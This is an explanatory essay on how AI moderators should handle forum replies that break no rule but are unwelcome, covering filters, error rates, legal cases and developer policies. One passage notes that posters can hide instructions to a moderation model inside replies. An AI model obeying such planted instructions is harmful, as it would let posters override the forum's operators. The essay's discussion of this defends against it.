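# How an AI Moderator Should Treat Replies That Are Legitimate but Unwelcome

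## What legitimate but unwelcome replies are, and how AI moderators sort them

Content moderation means deciding which posts to keep on a website and which to remove. Volunteers do it on small forums and paid reviewers do it on large social networks, though software now makes many of the decisions on both. Few people mind when spam or a threat is removed. Problems arise with replies that break no rule but that someone with power over the page wants removed, such as a customer's objection to a price rise or a comment in English so odd that nobody is sure what it means.

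Human and automated moderators tend to confuse whether a reply is legitimate with whether it is welcome. A reply is *legitimate* if it breaks no stated rule and bears on the purpose of the discussion. It is *unwelcome* if the host, the moderators or most readers would rather not see it, whatever the rules say. Moderators can judge whether a reply is legitimate by reading the rules and the thread, but to find out whether it is welcome, they have to ask people how they feel about it or count their votes. Reddit, a discussion site of many separately run communities, makes much the same distinction in its content policy, which describes a community's culture as shaped explicitly by the rules moderators enforce and implicitly by upvotes, downvotes and discussion.

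### An example thread

A software company announces on its user forum that it will end its free plan, and includes a table of prices for the paid plans. The forum's two rules of conduct ban advertising and attacks on people. The announcement gets five replies.

- **A**, dissent: "This is a mistake. Reverse it."
- **B**, sharp criticism: "The pricing plan is garbage and the cost table contradicts itself."
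- **C**, odd phrasing: "Free plan go, then the small ones sit outside the door."
- **D**, an insult to a named employee: "Priya in billing is an idiot."
- **E**, an advert: "Running shoes 40% off this week, link in my profile."

D and E each break a stated rule. A, B and C break none, and all three are about the announcement, so they are legitimate. B is rude about a plan and a table, but not about a person. C takes a moment to understand, but the writer seems to mean that small customers will have no way to get started once the free plan goes. The company would probably prefer not to have any of these three replies on the page.

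Since the two questions are separate, they give four combinations.

| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | "Can I export my files before the plan ends?" | A, B and C |
| **Breaks a rule** | A popular member calls the writer of A a freeloader, and forty people like the remark | D and E |

The freeloader remark deserves the most attention because a moderator who goes by the group's mood would leave it up and remove A, when the rules call for removing the remark and keeping A.

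The company is also in an awkward position because it is both the target of the criticism and the *platform*, which runs the service and sets the instructions for any automated moderator. The *community* is everyone else on the forum: the members who post, the larger number who only read, and any volunteers who help to moderate.

### Three kinds of automated moderator

The simplest kind is the keyword filter, which barely counts as AI. It compares each new reply with a list of words or patterns that someone has written, and acts on any match. On Reddit, volunteer moderators can configure a bot called AutoModerator to report or delete every comment that contains certain words. Its key advantage, according to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), is that the moderators control it entirely, though such hard-coded rules are prone to mistakes.

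Suppose the filter on the software company's forum lists "garbage", "idiot" and "% off". It correctly removes D and E, but wrongly removes B. It leaves up the insult "Priya should find a job that needs no arithmetic" because it contains no listed word. The filter only matches characters in the reply. It doesn't use the announcement or the cost table, and it can't distinguish calling a plan garbage from calling a person garbage.

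A trained classifier uses labelled examples instead of the list. People label thousands of posts as violations or non-violations, and a training program adjusts a statistical model until its output fits the labels. The model then gives each new reply a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the platform treats as the estimated probability of a violation. The platform sets a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025) and learns an approximation of it from what the labelled examples have in common. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) points out that the platform may need freshly labelled data or a modified model when the rules change.

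Suppose a classifier for insulting language gives the five replies these invented scores: A 0.10, B 0.78, C 0.35, D 0.93, E 0.03. With a threshold of 0.7, the system removes B and D. With a threshold of 0.9, it removes only D, which is the right result, but both thresholds would miss a politely worded insult that scored 0.6. No sensible threshold catches E, because it is a shoe advert with no insult in it and the model's labels covered only insults.

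The best-known classifier of this type is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Forum owners could also connect it to their own sites, for example through a plugin for Discourse, a forum program. The plugin's notes include an example of a mistake. At the default threshold, the standard model flags "I f*****g love you man", but a separate model for severe toxicity does not. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026, because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has dropped. A forum owner asked on Discourse's support site whether general language models could replace Perspective, and was told that they could.

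A language model can work from the rules as written, so a forum owner can change a rule by editing its text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which the operator combines a task instruction, the policy and the content under review into one prompt, *q*. The model estimates P(*y* = 1 | *q*), the probability that the correct label *y* is "violation" given the prompt. It returns the label, the probability and a written chain of reasoning.

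This is an improvement for the example thread. If the policy reads "Do not attack people; criticism of products and decisions is fine", the prompt contains the distinction between B and D. A forum also does not need a large budget to try it. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) released a policy-reading model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. They report accuracy equal to or better than that of the leading models of the time across seven areas of harm.

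Reddit is also moving this way with Rules Hub, a new tool that uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule (Android Authority, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, 2026). Moderators still write the rules and choose whether a suspected violation is queued for human review, filtered or removed. They can also test a rule on old posts before turning it on. Reddit tested the tool in more than 700 communities and, as of August 2026, offered it to all new ones, but did not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Reddit plans for Rules Hub and two companion tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

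A language model sees only as much of the thread as the operator includes in the prompt. Reply C looks like noise on its own, but most people could work out what it means if they also saw the announcement, and so could a good model. Reply B claims that the cost table contradicts itself, which anyone can check, but only if they have the table. Operators do not always supply this context. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, which help to spot a shoe seller but don't help much with C. *Promptimizer* (2025), a study of filters that online creators set up for their own comment sections, found that the creators weighed many things beyond the text of a comment, whereas existing personal filters treat each comment independently.

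More context may not be enough, though. In *PluRule* (2026), a test built from 13,371 rule violations in 1,989 Reddit communities, extra context brought only marginal gains. Even with high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than a trivial baseline. Violations of widely shared rules, such as civility and the ban on self-promotion, which D and E break, were easier to detect than violations of rules peculiar to one community. Several newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty remains.

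OpenAI concedes that its policy-reading model has other weaknesses. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat it, and it is slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves a closer look. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) raises different objections. The model developer's instructions take priority over a forum's policy, so "what looks like writing hard rules" only adds one more instruction. A poster can also hide instructions to the model inside a reply. The paper concludes that such models should only assist human decisions. That seems too strict for shoe adverts, but it is a reasonable default for B.

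Some systems already combine features of classifiers and language models. Mazzoni and Failla tested two, Jev and Laya, that take in written rules and past decisions as a language model does but return only a choice, a score or a probability, as a classifier does. For each new post, they retrieved the five most similar earlier cases. With these precedents, Jev generally got better at picking the exact rule. Laya often found violations more or less readily without getting better at telling them from other posts. A vendor's report that a new version "removes more" therefore doesn't show that it is better at identifying violations.

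All three kinds of moderator can remove replies the company dislikes as if the replies had broken a rule, even when nobody intends this. Somebody might add "garbage" to the keyword list after a bad week. A classifier trained on the decisions of moderators who have removed complaints for years can learn to remove them too. A language model might remove "This is a mistake. Reverse it." because the written policy asks members to "keep it constructive".

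### How much of the work is automatic

According to Neumann and colleagues, a classifier now screens posts before any person reviews them on nearly every big social network, and people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data. In 2026 language models began to take over the human work too. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the clearest case. In March it announced that it would spread more advanced AI enforcement across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of its review requests, and Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

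The half is a share of review requests, not of all posts. Meta already used automated tools alongside its reviewers, but software now handles many of the cases that people used to decide. The heise online article *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* notes that the older tools sometimes struggled with satire and with changes in everyday language.

People still make some decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives as examples the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account and reports to law enforcement. Both are much more serious than a quarrel over one rude comment.

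Whether the change has improved moderation is disputed. Employees told the *Guardian* in November that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replies that its models make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and outsiders have little to check either account against because platforms have disclosed little about how such systems work or how they test them, according to an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that Wallace cites.

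### Counting the mistakes

"Fewer mistakes" can also mean several things. A *wrongful removal*, or false positive, takes down a legitimate reply. A *missed violation*, or false negative, leaves up a reply that breaks the rules. *Precision* is the share of removed replies that broke a rule. A system can score very well on one of these measures and poorly on another, mostly because rule-breaking replies are rare.

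Take an invented forum with 10,000 replies, of which 300 break a rule and the other 9,700 are legitimate. An automatic filter catches 270 of the 300, or 90%. It also flags 5% of the legitimate ones. Both rates sound respectable. But 5% of 9,700 is 485, so if the forum removes everything the filter flags, 755 replies come down, and

precision = 270 ÷ (270 + 485) ≈ 36%.

Nearly two in three of the removed replies broke no rule. This is not unusual, because legitimate replies outnumber violations by more than thirty to one. Even though the filter removed only a small share of the legitimate replies, they outnumbered the violations it caught. To reach a precision of 90% while still catching 270 violations, the filter could wrongly remove only 30 replies, about 0.3% of the legitimate ones.

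Test results can hide the problem, because test sets often contain a much higher proportion of violations than a real forum does. In one set that Mazzoni and Failla used, taken from the social network Bluesky, 1,105 of the 3,689 posts are unsafe, or about 30%. With that proportion of violations, the same invented filter would have a precision of about 89%. A forum owner who bought the filter because of that figure would find it less precise on their own forum.

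Moderators quickly notice low precision when a model reports comments to them. During the work for *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, a model reported toxic comments on a Reddit community to its moderators, who asked the researchers to shut it down because so many of the reports were wrong. If the model had removed the comments automatically, the moderators would have had far fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

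Raising the threshold flags fewer legitimate replies but misses more violations. Suppose that at a higher setting the invented filter flags only 1% of legitimate replies, 97 of them, but catches 200 violations instead of 270. Precision rises to 67%, and missed violations go from 30 to 100. Whether that is better overall depends on the violations. Missing seventy more insults to Priya is more serious than missing seventy more shoe adverts, which are a nuisance, so a forum might reasonably set one threshold for advertising and another for abuse.

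The 5% error rate is also only an average. A filter is more likely to wrongly remove replies that resemble violations, so B is at greater risk than "Can I export my files?" Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,700 legitimate replies are sharp criticism, and that they receive 300 of the 485 wrongful flags. A sharply critical reply then has a 30% chance of wrongful removal, compared with about 2% for other legitimate replies, though the overall rate is still 5%.

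## Deciding what is owed to the poster, the community and the platform

A customer whose sharp criticism has a 30% chance of wrongful removal has good reason to complain. So does a member who has to scroll past shoe adverts, and the company that pays for the forum thinks it does too when someone there calls its pricing plan garbage. A moderation model cannot please all three. Whoever sets one up should decide beforehand what the forum owes to each, or the training data and instructions will determine by default which side the model favours.

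### The poster

The forum owes each poster a judgment on whether their reply broke a rule, whatever the moderator thinks of their opinion. It doesn't matter whether the poster of A is right that ending the free plan is a mistake.

The main reason is fairness, since posters can read the rules before they write but can't predict what the company will dislike. The moderator is also in a bad position to judge the opinion, because an announcement and a table of prices don't show how many paying customers started on the free plan. If it had to remove mistaken opinions, on this forum the company would have to tell it which ones were mistaken.

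Huang (2024) writes in *Content Moderation by LLM* that when no rule applies to a post, moderators can treat whatever is not prohibited as permitted. That principle settles A. A vague rule causes more trouble than a missing one because it can support several reasonable results. For example, moderators could cite "keep it constructive" to justify either keeping or removing A.

The forum does not owe the writer of A agreement, an answer or a place at the top of the page. It also can't promise that every decision will be correct, since no court system manages that. But posters can fairly ask that the mistakes don't fall mainly on people like them. Huang gives the example of a system that is 99.99% accurate but makes most of its few errors against gay and transgender people or racial minorities. Much less is at stake for people who complain about software prices, but a filter that makes most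 of its mistakes on sharp criticism has a similar fault.

### The community

Members need a discussion they can use, so the moderator owes it to them to remove D and E. Leaving abuse up can also reduce speech. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a study of how moderation by language models affects human rights, points out that people who feel unsafe often censor themselves or leave, particularly women and members of marginalised groups. If Priya's colleagues stop answering questions on the forum because of replies like D, everyone else loses the answers.

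Members also have a claim to the scope they chose. A support group for bereaved parents can exclude arguments about the funeral industry, and a forum for bug reports can exclude all talk of prices. The case for allowing this is strong. Small communities are useful because they focus on a particular subject, and people who gathered for a purpose have a right not to listen to someone who wants to talk about something else. A person turned away from one community can usually find another or start one.

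But limiting the topic is different from limiting opinions about it. A bug forum that excludes all talk of prices treats "the prices are fair" and "the prices are a scandal" alike. If it keeps the first and removes the second, it has a rule about opinions, even if it calls the rule "staying on topic". Some communities have such rules openly. A band's fan club can turn away people who hate the band, and nobody who joins is misled. The software company can't easily claim the same exemption, because it announced a price change on a general user forum and opened the announcement to replies.

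Hearing disagreement may also be in members' interest, even when they would rather not hear it. Psychologists have tested this idea.

### Whether dissent helps a group

Much of the evidence goes back to the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. In an experiment that Nemeth and Julianne Kwan published in 1987, participants looked at strings of letters and named the first word they noticed. The experimenters told them that either most or only a few of the other people had noticed a different word, spelled backwards. Participants then made as many words as they could from new strings. Those who thought a majority had read backwards tended to copy that method, while those who thought a minority had done so tried reading forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

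The dissenters in this experiment helped by prompting other people to search more widely, even though they didn't have a better answer themselves. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in small groups choosing among job candidates, where the information was divided so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members began with different favourites found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even when none of the first favourites was right. Other work by Nemeth suggests that the disagreement should be sincere, since someone playing devil's advocate stimulated less fresh thinking than a real dissenter.

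But when Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart pooled studies of working teams in 2003, they found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. This is a correlation, and failing teams probably argue more, but it is still a reason not to assume that conflict helps.

A forum also differs from the groups in the experiments, whose participants shared a task and had to take in what the dissenter thought. Thousands of customers reading a price announcement have no decision to make together, and most will skip the replies. Reply A gives them no reason to reconsider except that somebody objects. Reply B is ruder but fits the experiments better, because a reader who sees that the cost table contradicts itself may go back and check it. The research is a good reason not to remove dissent merely because it causes discomfort, but it doesn't show that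 every complaint improves the discussion.

In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Aaron Halfaker and colleagues sampled newcomers to the English Wikipedia from different years and had people rate their early edits to separate well-meaning newcomers from vandals. They then checked whether other editors or automated tools had rejected the edits and whether the newcomers stayed. Well-meaning newcomers had become more likely to have their edits rejected, and those whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay. The researchers partly blamed the tools that editors had adopted against vandalism.

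The study was observational, so some of the newcomers who left might have left anyway. Some of an encyclopedia's reasons for rejecting well-meant edits also don't apply to forum replies. Still, the study suggests a loss that the forum's owner could easily overlook. If the moderation model removes reply C because of its odd English, the writer may never come back, and the community would lose whatever that person would have posted later.

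### Free expression on large platforms

The argument that a rejected poster can go elsewhere weakens as a service grows. Someone excluded from the network where their town discusses its council loses much more than someone excluded from a knitting forum. Critics of large platforms therefore want them to respect freedom of expression much as states must, and usually take their standard from international human-rights law.

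The standard comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state may restrict expression only under a law, and only where this is necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. As Wisniak sets it out, a restriction has to pass a test of legality, necessity and proportionality. Applied to a moderator, the test runs roughly as follows:

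1. Legality: did a published rule, clear enough to follow, cover the reply?
2. Necessity: does removing the reply protect someone from one of the recognised harms?
3. Proportionality: would a milder measure protect them as well?

Removing reply D passes easily. The forum bans attacks on people, the reply insults a named employee, and a label or a warning would leave the insult on the page. Removing reply A fails the first step because no rule covers it. If the company published a rule against complaints about prices, removing A might pass the first step but would fail the second, since annoyance at a company's pricing is not on the list of harms.

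The Covenant binds states. Companies have a weaker obligation, a responsibility to respect human rights under the United Nations' guiding principles on business. Wisniak accepts that platforms may set stricter standards than human-rights law would allow a government, provided that their rules and practices remain necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. A government would find it hard to justify a ban on swearing, for example, but such bans are ordinary on forums. The conditions still leave a lot of room for argument. Applied literally, they would force the fan club to admit people who hate the band, which seems a good reason to keep the full test for services that people can't easily avoid.

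The test also applies to the moderation system itself. Wisniak cites an early language-model moderator from 2024 that left 92.3% of acceptable posts alone but caught only 43.1% of violations. On the invented forum of 10,000 replies, it would flag about 747 legitimate replies to catch about 129 of the 300 violations. Newer models should do better, but letting a system with those error rates delete replies on its own would be hard to call proportionate when the forum could send the flagged replies to a person instead.

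Part of what a platform owes its users is law in the European Union. Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires online services to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce their terms, and to have due regard to the rights of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression. The article applies to small hosting services as well as large networks. It doesn't prescribe what a service's rules must be, and "due regard" does not amount to a right to post. But a company that enforced a rule against its critics and ignored the same conduct by its fans would struggle to defend its enforcement as objective.

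### Judging the moderator by more than accuracy

Huang argues that platforms decide what people may say without a constitution or an election behind them, so they have to justify their power in some other way. Researchers who test language models as moderators mostly measure accuracy, and Huang proposes measuring legitimacy instead. Huang calls a moderation system legitimate when people have good reason to accept its power. This is separate from whether a reply is legitimate, and such a system could still remove some legitimate replies by mistake.

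Huang's proposal depends on separating easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case the answer is clear, and the moderator should be accurate, fast and open about what it does. A case is hard when the facts or context are complicated, when the rule is vague, when two rules conflict, or when the wording of a rule works against its purpose. People will disagree about the right answer in hard cases, so the moderator should give good reasons and let those affected take part, for instance by commenting or appealing.

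One of Huang's examples resembles the software company's situation. Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", because "cowardly" described a negative character trait. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, agreed that the removal followed Facebook's written standards but overturned it because it conflicted with Facebook's stated values and with human-rights law. Checking a reply against the rule is therefore not enough, because the rule may be a bad one.

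Huang argues that consensus is often out of reach, citing the US Supreme Court's free-speech cases. The court decided 43 in the 20 years to June 2024, with dissents in 26 and a five-to-four split in 7. But the court mostly takes cases that other judges have found difficult, so its disagreements are weak evidence of how often people would disagree about ordinary forum replies. Huang also accepts Meta's account that most moderation decisions are simple.

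Accuracy therefore still matters a great deal. Reply A is an easy case under the company's two rules, and a courteous explanation and a well-run appeal would not make its removal right. Giving hard cases a looser standard is also risky, because a company can make any complaint a hard case by writing a vague enough rule. Huang argued that language models' accuracy is worth less in easy cases because the models are slow and expensive, but small models like Chakrabarti and colleagues' have since weakened that objection. The proposal is most useful for cases like reply B, where reasonable moderators might disagree about whether calling a plan garbage attacks the people who wrote it.

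### The company

The company also has claims, which advocates of free expression tend to overlook. It pays for the forum, is legally responsible for it and gets the blame when something goes wrong. It needs a moderation model that predictably follows its lawful instructions, including unexplained ones. If the company wants every reply that mentions a lawsuit sent to its lawyers, or a low threshold for adverts during a sale, the model shouldn't ask for a justification. The model should also protect the company from liability, for example by quickly taking down a customer's bank details.

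In the United States, a private company has wide legal freedom over its own forum because the First Amendment restrains the government. When a city or a federal agency opens a page to public comments, officials can generally set reasonable limits on the subject but can't exclude one side of it. In *PETA v. Tabak*, an appeals court ruled against a federal health agency's keyword filters. A private company has no such duty, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to carry as expression protected by the First Amendment. Section 230, a federal statute, also shields websites from most liability for what users post and for removing in good faith what the websites consider objectionable.

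A model that told the software company it had no legal right to hide A would usually be wrong, at least in the United States. But the company's wish to hide a reply is not always reason enough to do it, most clearly when hiding replies deceives people who read the remaining ones.

### Fashion Nova's missing reviews

According to a US Federal Trade Commission complaint (FTC, 2022), the clothing retailer Fashion Nova used another firm's software to post four- and five-star customer reviews on its website automatically and hold lower-rated ones for the company's approval. From late 2015 until November 2019, the company approved none of the hundreds of thousands of reviews it had held. This should worry any forum that plans to "hold for review" whatever its model flags as doubtful, because complaints left in a queue stay hidden even if nobody deletes them.

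The FTC charged Fashion Nova with deception, alleging that shoppers would think the reviews reflected everyone who had submitted one, when the company had left out unhappy customers and inflated the average rating. The harm was mainly to readers, who lost information they could have used before buying a dress. Fashion Nova called the allegations inaccurate and deceptive (D'Innocenzio, 2022, *FTC fines fashion retailer for suppressing negative reviews*). The company settled, so no court ruled on them.

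Under the final order, which the FTC approved in March 2022, Fashion Nova had to pay $4.2 million and post all reviews of products it was still selling, except those with obscene, sexually explicit, racist or unlawful content and those unrelated to its products or to services such as shipping and returns. The FTC also wrote to ten companies that manage reviews for other businesses, warning them that it is illegal to avoid collecting or publishing negative reviews.

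The FTC later made the principle a general rule in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), published in August 2024 and in force since that October. A business that suppresses reviews because of their rating or negative sentiment may not give the false impression that the reviews on its site represent all or most of those submitted. The rule also bars anyone from using groundless legal threats, physical threats or intimidation to try to get a review removed. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to companies suspected of breaking the rule, puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. It also states that the rule covers a business that hires a third party to filter its reviews, so buying an AI moderator from a vendor would presumably be no defence.

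The rule lets businesses withhold reviews that are abusive, vulgar, clearly false or wholly unrelated to what they sell, as long as they apply the same criteria whatever the sentiment. A shop that rejects "this jacket is garbage" for its language must also reject "every other jacket is garbage, buy this one". Similarly, FTC staff say a business may exclude reviews that mention other companies' products if it excludes the favourable ones too. Putting the most helpful reviews first doesn't count as suppression, even if some negative ones end up at the bottom. But the staff warn that arranging reviews so that negative ones are hard to find could still break the general law against unfair and deceptive practices.

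"Unrelated" is the easiest of these exceptions to stretch. PowerReviews, a firm that moderates reviews for retailers, has narrowed its equivalent label, "Irrelevant", to gibberish, nonsense and completely off-topic content. The label no longer covers reviews that are mainly about shipping or service. For US accounts, the firm publishes those reviews on the retailer's own site but doesn't pass them on to other shops.

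The review rule probably doesn't protect A. It applies to evaluations on a site or page "dedicated in whole or in part" to receiving them, and a thread under a price announcement doesn't fit that description well. The rule also targets false impressions, so it probably wouldn't cover a page openly labelled as a selection of favourable comments. But if the company hid A, B and C and then linked to the thread from its home page with the words "See what our customers think of the new plans", that would be very close to what the FTC accused Fashion Nova of doing, and the general law on deception might well apply.

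### What the model's developer requires

Most companies will use a model built by another firm, which has its own views on how the model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish theirs, but they wrote them mainly with conversational assistants in mind, so applying them to a forum moderator takes some inference.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The software company would count as a developer, so the model should generally do what the company asks. Two of the values limit this. Honesty requires the model to be truthful about what it knows and does, and care requires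 it to attend to the circumstances of the people affected.

Anthropic has a similar hierarchy. *Claude's Constitution*, the final authority on how Anthropic wants its models to behave, ranks Anthropic first, then "operators", the businesses that build on its models, and then users. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator rather like a fairly trusted employer, and to follow restrictive instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline models. Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a forum owner shouldn't assume that a purpose-built moderation model does.

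The person who wrote A has no place in either hierarchy, because a poster on a moderated forum isn't the model's user and the reply is material for the model to examine. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, puts "untrusted text" at the bottom of the levels of authority, so an instruction in a reply telling the model to approve it should have no effect. But a person with no authority over the model can still have a claim to fair treatment from it. Anthropic wants Claude to show decency to people it isn't working for, and OpenAI's value of care suggests the same.

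Under the January constitution, Claude should be even-handed on politics by default and serve people across ideological divides. According to OpenAI, an earlier Model Spec made objectivity the default and forbade the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the new one probably keeps this approach. These passages concern what a model says, but it seems reasonable to extend them to what it removes, since a moderator that deletes one side's replies slants a discussion at least as much as an assistant that gives a slanted answer. But operators can change many defaults, and even-handedness about elections doesn't obviously cover a quarrel over software prices.

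Neither developer wants its model to take it upon itself to defend free speech on other people's websites. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously" and prefers that models follow the chain of command. That is a reason for a moderator not to quietly ignore instructions it dislikes. The honesty requirement is an equally good reason for it not to call A abusive because its operator wants A gone. The published rules may not help much with subtler cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

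### An order of precedence

When the claims conflict, the moderator needs to know which comes first. The following order seems the most defensible for a forum like the software company's:

1. The law, and the limits set by the model's developer.
2. The forum's published rules, applied in the same way to every side.
3. The company's other lawful instructions, as long as they don't require the model to bend the published rules or misreport its decisions.
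4. The preferences of members, for example about which replies to show first.

If nothing on the list gives a reason to remove a reply, it stays up.

The second and third places are the most open to dispute, since the company owns the forum and may ask why its rules should outrank its own instructions. They should because the company wrote the rules and members relied on them when they posted. The company can still change the rules whenever it likes, as long as it announces the change. Members' preferences come last because a remark can be popular and still be an insult, as the one about freeloaders was.

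Suppose the company now adds "Hide complaints about the new prices" to the model's instructions. In the United States the law probably allows this, unless the company presents the thread as a fair picture of customers' opinions. In the European Union it would be harder to reconcile with Article 14(4). The published rules give no reason to hide A and don't mention opinions, yet the new instruction would make the model treat one opinion differently from its opposite. So the model should leave A up, record that it broke no rule, and tell the company's staff that it didn't follow the instruction because it conflicts with the published rules.

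The company can still close the thread, answer the complaint, or publish a rule that all comments on prices go to a feedback page. Under that rule, the model should move both A and "Great news, long overdue".

It might instead publish a rule that bans complaints about prices and allows praise. On a large social network, this rule should fail the human-rights test. On a small company's forum in the United States, it would be petty but probably lawful, and customers would at least know what they could post. A moderation model could reasonably enforce the rule on new replies if it gave "complaint about prices" as the reason for each removal and didn't call the replies abusive.

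## Writing rules for "off-topic" and "unclear"

Few companies would publish a rule against complaints about their prices, but a moderator can remove the same complaints under the much more common rules against off-topic or unclear replies. Someone who wanted to remove A could argue that it is off-topic because the announcement is about the new plans, while A is about whether the company should have changed anything. C is even easier to remove as unclear, since the moderator only has to decide that it makes no sense.

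Both labels are vague, and they sound neutral because neither mentions an opinion. They also don't require the moderator to show that a reply harmed anyone. A moderator who removes D as abuse has to point to an insult and its target, but they can remove A as off-topic just by defining the topic narrowly. They may do this in good faith, since after reading forty complaints about the prices, the next one can seem beside the point.

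*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) sorts the rules of 2,281 Reddit communities from 2011 to 2023 into twelve categories. Rules against off-topic and low-effort posts made up about a quarter of all rules, nearly twice as many as rules on harassment and civility. They also changed the least, though harassment rules were almost as stable. These figures are approximate, because a language model did the sorting and matched the majority view of human coders only 67% of the time. The researchers conclude that communities widely share these basic norms and rarely need to revise them. Another possibility is that moderators have little reason to make a rule more precise when it lets them remove almost anything.

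### The word filters in *PETA v. Tabak*

The court case *PETA v. Tabak* shows what can happen when nobody defines "off-topic". The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and carries out medical research, including experiments on animals. Supporters of the animal-rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) regularly protested against these experiments in comments on NIH's Facebook and Instagram pages. NIH's published guidelines banned off-topic posts, repetitive posts and "undecipherable language". It enforced them mainly with filters that hid any comment containing a listed word. Between them, the lists for the two sites included "animal", "monkey", "testing", "cruel", "torture" and, until December 2021, "PETA".

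In May 2021 Madeline Krasno, an activist who had worked in a primate laboratory, commented under an NIH picture of a cell infected with COVID-19. Krasno asked for "an open conversation about all the animal testing you fund", and the filter hid the comment. Under a post about post-traumatic stress disorder, Krasno described being diagnosed with it after working in the laboratory, which NIH funded. The filter hid that comment too, but the same message appeared when Krasno put spaces between the letters of the listed words. The first comment was arguably off-topic, but the second was plainly about the subject of the post.

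PETA, Krasno and another activist sued, and in March 2023 District Judge Howell ruled for NIH in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak*. The judge had good reasons to take the agency's problem seriously. Under a post about caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, demands to "FREE THE BEAGLES" drowned out the few comments about caregivers. During an NIH chat on Twitter, one person complained of missing posts about Alzheimer's and retina problems that mattered to their family. Some posts drew hundreds of comments, in one case 576, and NIH argued that reviewing each one was impractical.

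Howell thought "off-topic" was clear enough in its ordinary sense. The filters hid some relevant comments and left up irrelevant ones, such as a comment under a post about brain activity demanding the return of the television presenter Chris Cuomo, but Howell didn't expect perfect enforcement. In Howell's view, the filters excluded a subject, animal testing, that the activists could still discuss on their own pages.

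The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in July 2024, in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak*. It agreed with Howell that NIH could limit comments to the subject of each post, so the ruling doesn't threaten off-topic rules in general. But Judge Garcia, writing for the court, found NIH's rule unreasonable because of how the agency had applied it.

One problem was that NIH had not defined "off-topic" in its guidelines, for its moderators, or in court. Garcia gave the example of a post about a researcher who regularly experimented on animals but hadn't done so in the study the post described. Reasonable people could disagree about whether criticism of the researcher's other work was on-topic. NIH also complained of repetitive comments without saying how many were too many.

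The filters also applied regardless of what the post was about. In July 2021 NIH published a photograph of an anaesthetised zebrafish's eye. The filters would have hidden the comment "animal testing on zebrafish is cruel", although NIH's own lawyer admitted that comments about animal testing were on-topic there. The lawyer argued that a rule can be reasonable even if it produces some mistakes, but this kind of mistake would not have been rare, because a substantial share of the NIH posts in evidence showed animals or discussed research on them.

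Nobody at NIH checked the hidden comments for mistakes, turned the filters off for posts about animals or routinely reviewed the lists. Posters typically received no notice that the filter had hidden their comment, and they had little or no way to ask for it back. Garcia contrasted this with pornography filters in public libraries, which the Supreme Court had allowed partly because a reader could ask a librarian to unblock a site.

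Records from Reddit suggest that this kind of review is worth having. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 mostly political communities. In about one case in seven, two or more moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions. In 93% of the disputes where a bot acted first and a person acted last, the person had directly restored something the bot removed. This figure covers only disputed cases, so it doesn't show how often the bots were wrong overall. The records also end in November 2022, before language models became common in moderation.

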